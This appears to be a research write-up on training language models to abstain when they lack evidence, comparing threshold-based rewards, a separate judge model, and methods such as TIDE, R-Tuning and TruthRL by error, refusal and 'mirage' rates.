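*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used a reward that depends on a threshold τ stated in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and a refusal earns 0. Answering is worthwhile when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above τ, as under the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with several versions of this reward and found that a model that never declines to answer can't learn from it when to decline. Suppose the model writes eight replies to a question, two right and six wrong. At a threshold of 0.6, the right answers earn 0.4 and the wrong ones −0.6. At 0.9, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. In both cases the right answers are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. Training responds only to these differences, so the threshold has no effect unless at least one of the replies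 is a refusal.

The original model scored an average of −0.141 on factual questions from TriviaQA. The four versions of the training raised this to between −0.027 and 0.009, which is about what a model would score by declining every question. None of the planned comparisons between the versions gave a clear result over three random seeds.

The researchers got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a second model to judge whether each answer was right. With a filter based on the original model's own confidence, the system answered 20.2% of the questions, and the share of wrong answers was 23.0%. With the second model, it answered 30.9%, and the share of wrong answers fell to 14.5%. But on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the system would still have scored higher by declining every question.

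The table below shows what each kind of training favours when the model has no evidence. The example is a model that has no idea whether "kichwa" means head or tail.

| Training | Missing scan | "Kichwa" | Unknown birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | Refusal | Not covered | Not covered |
| R-Tuning | "No", sure | A guess, sure half the time | A date, unsure |
| TruthRL | "No" | A guess or a refusal, equally | Refusal |
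| Right answer plus Brier penalty | "No", 90% | A guess, 50% | A date, 0.3% |
| Threshold of 0.75 | "No" | Refusal | Refusal |

Of these methods, only TIDE favours refusing when the scan is missing, because only its targets depend on whether the evidence is there.

### Recognition or just a phrase

A model that declines more often after training may have learned to recognise missing evidence, or it may have learned only to give a stock refusal when a question resembles those in its training. Several results suggest that TIDE teaches more than a stock refusal. When the researchers left one of the ten fields out of training, the average mirage rate on the missing field was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% after training on all ten. On MMStar, a question set not used in training, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy stayed the same. For a model trained only with the second stage, blurring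 the correct images raised the refusal rate from 22.2% to 74.8%, so its refusals depended on what it could see.

The trained model also kept declining to answer when it was told to answer directly. This instruction raised the original model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but raised the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

The model may still have learned to recognise only specific kinds of missing evidence. It could learn to decline whenever an image is completely black, yet still describe an X-ray when the file is missing and it has only the user's words. Researchers could check for this by training a model on some kinds of missing evidence and testing it on others, such as a failed upload, a document without the relevant page, or a search that returned nothing. The earlier version of the TIDE study included one such test. It left wrong images from other fields out of the training,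 and the mirage rate on them still fell from 76.4% to 5.4%. However, the training did include wrong images from the same field, which are a similar kind of case.

For language models, the most informative test would compare two cases. In the first, the scan is missing and the model is asked whether the patient has a rare disease. In the second, the scan is blurred and might show any of several diseases. A model that has learned only to avoid likely mistakes will answer the first question, because "no" is probably right, and decline the second. A model that recognises missing evidence will say that it has no scan in the first case and that the scan is unclear in the second. It would also help to vary the format of the reply, since a model that has learned only a phrase may stop reporting the problem when the phrase doesn't fit.

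A reward could encourage both an admission and a useful number by scoring them separately. For example, a model could earn a point for correctly stating whether the scan arrived, and lose points according to the Brier score of its probability of pneumonia. When the scan is missing, the model would then score best by saying that no scan arrived and that the chance of pneumonia is about 10%. The developers would have to choose the training cases carefully, because the model would learn the rate of pneumonia in those cases.
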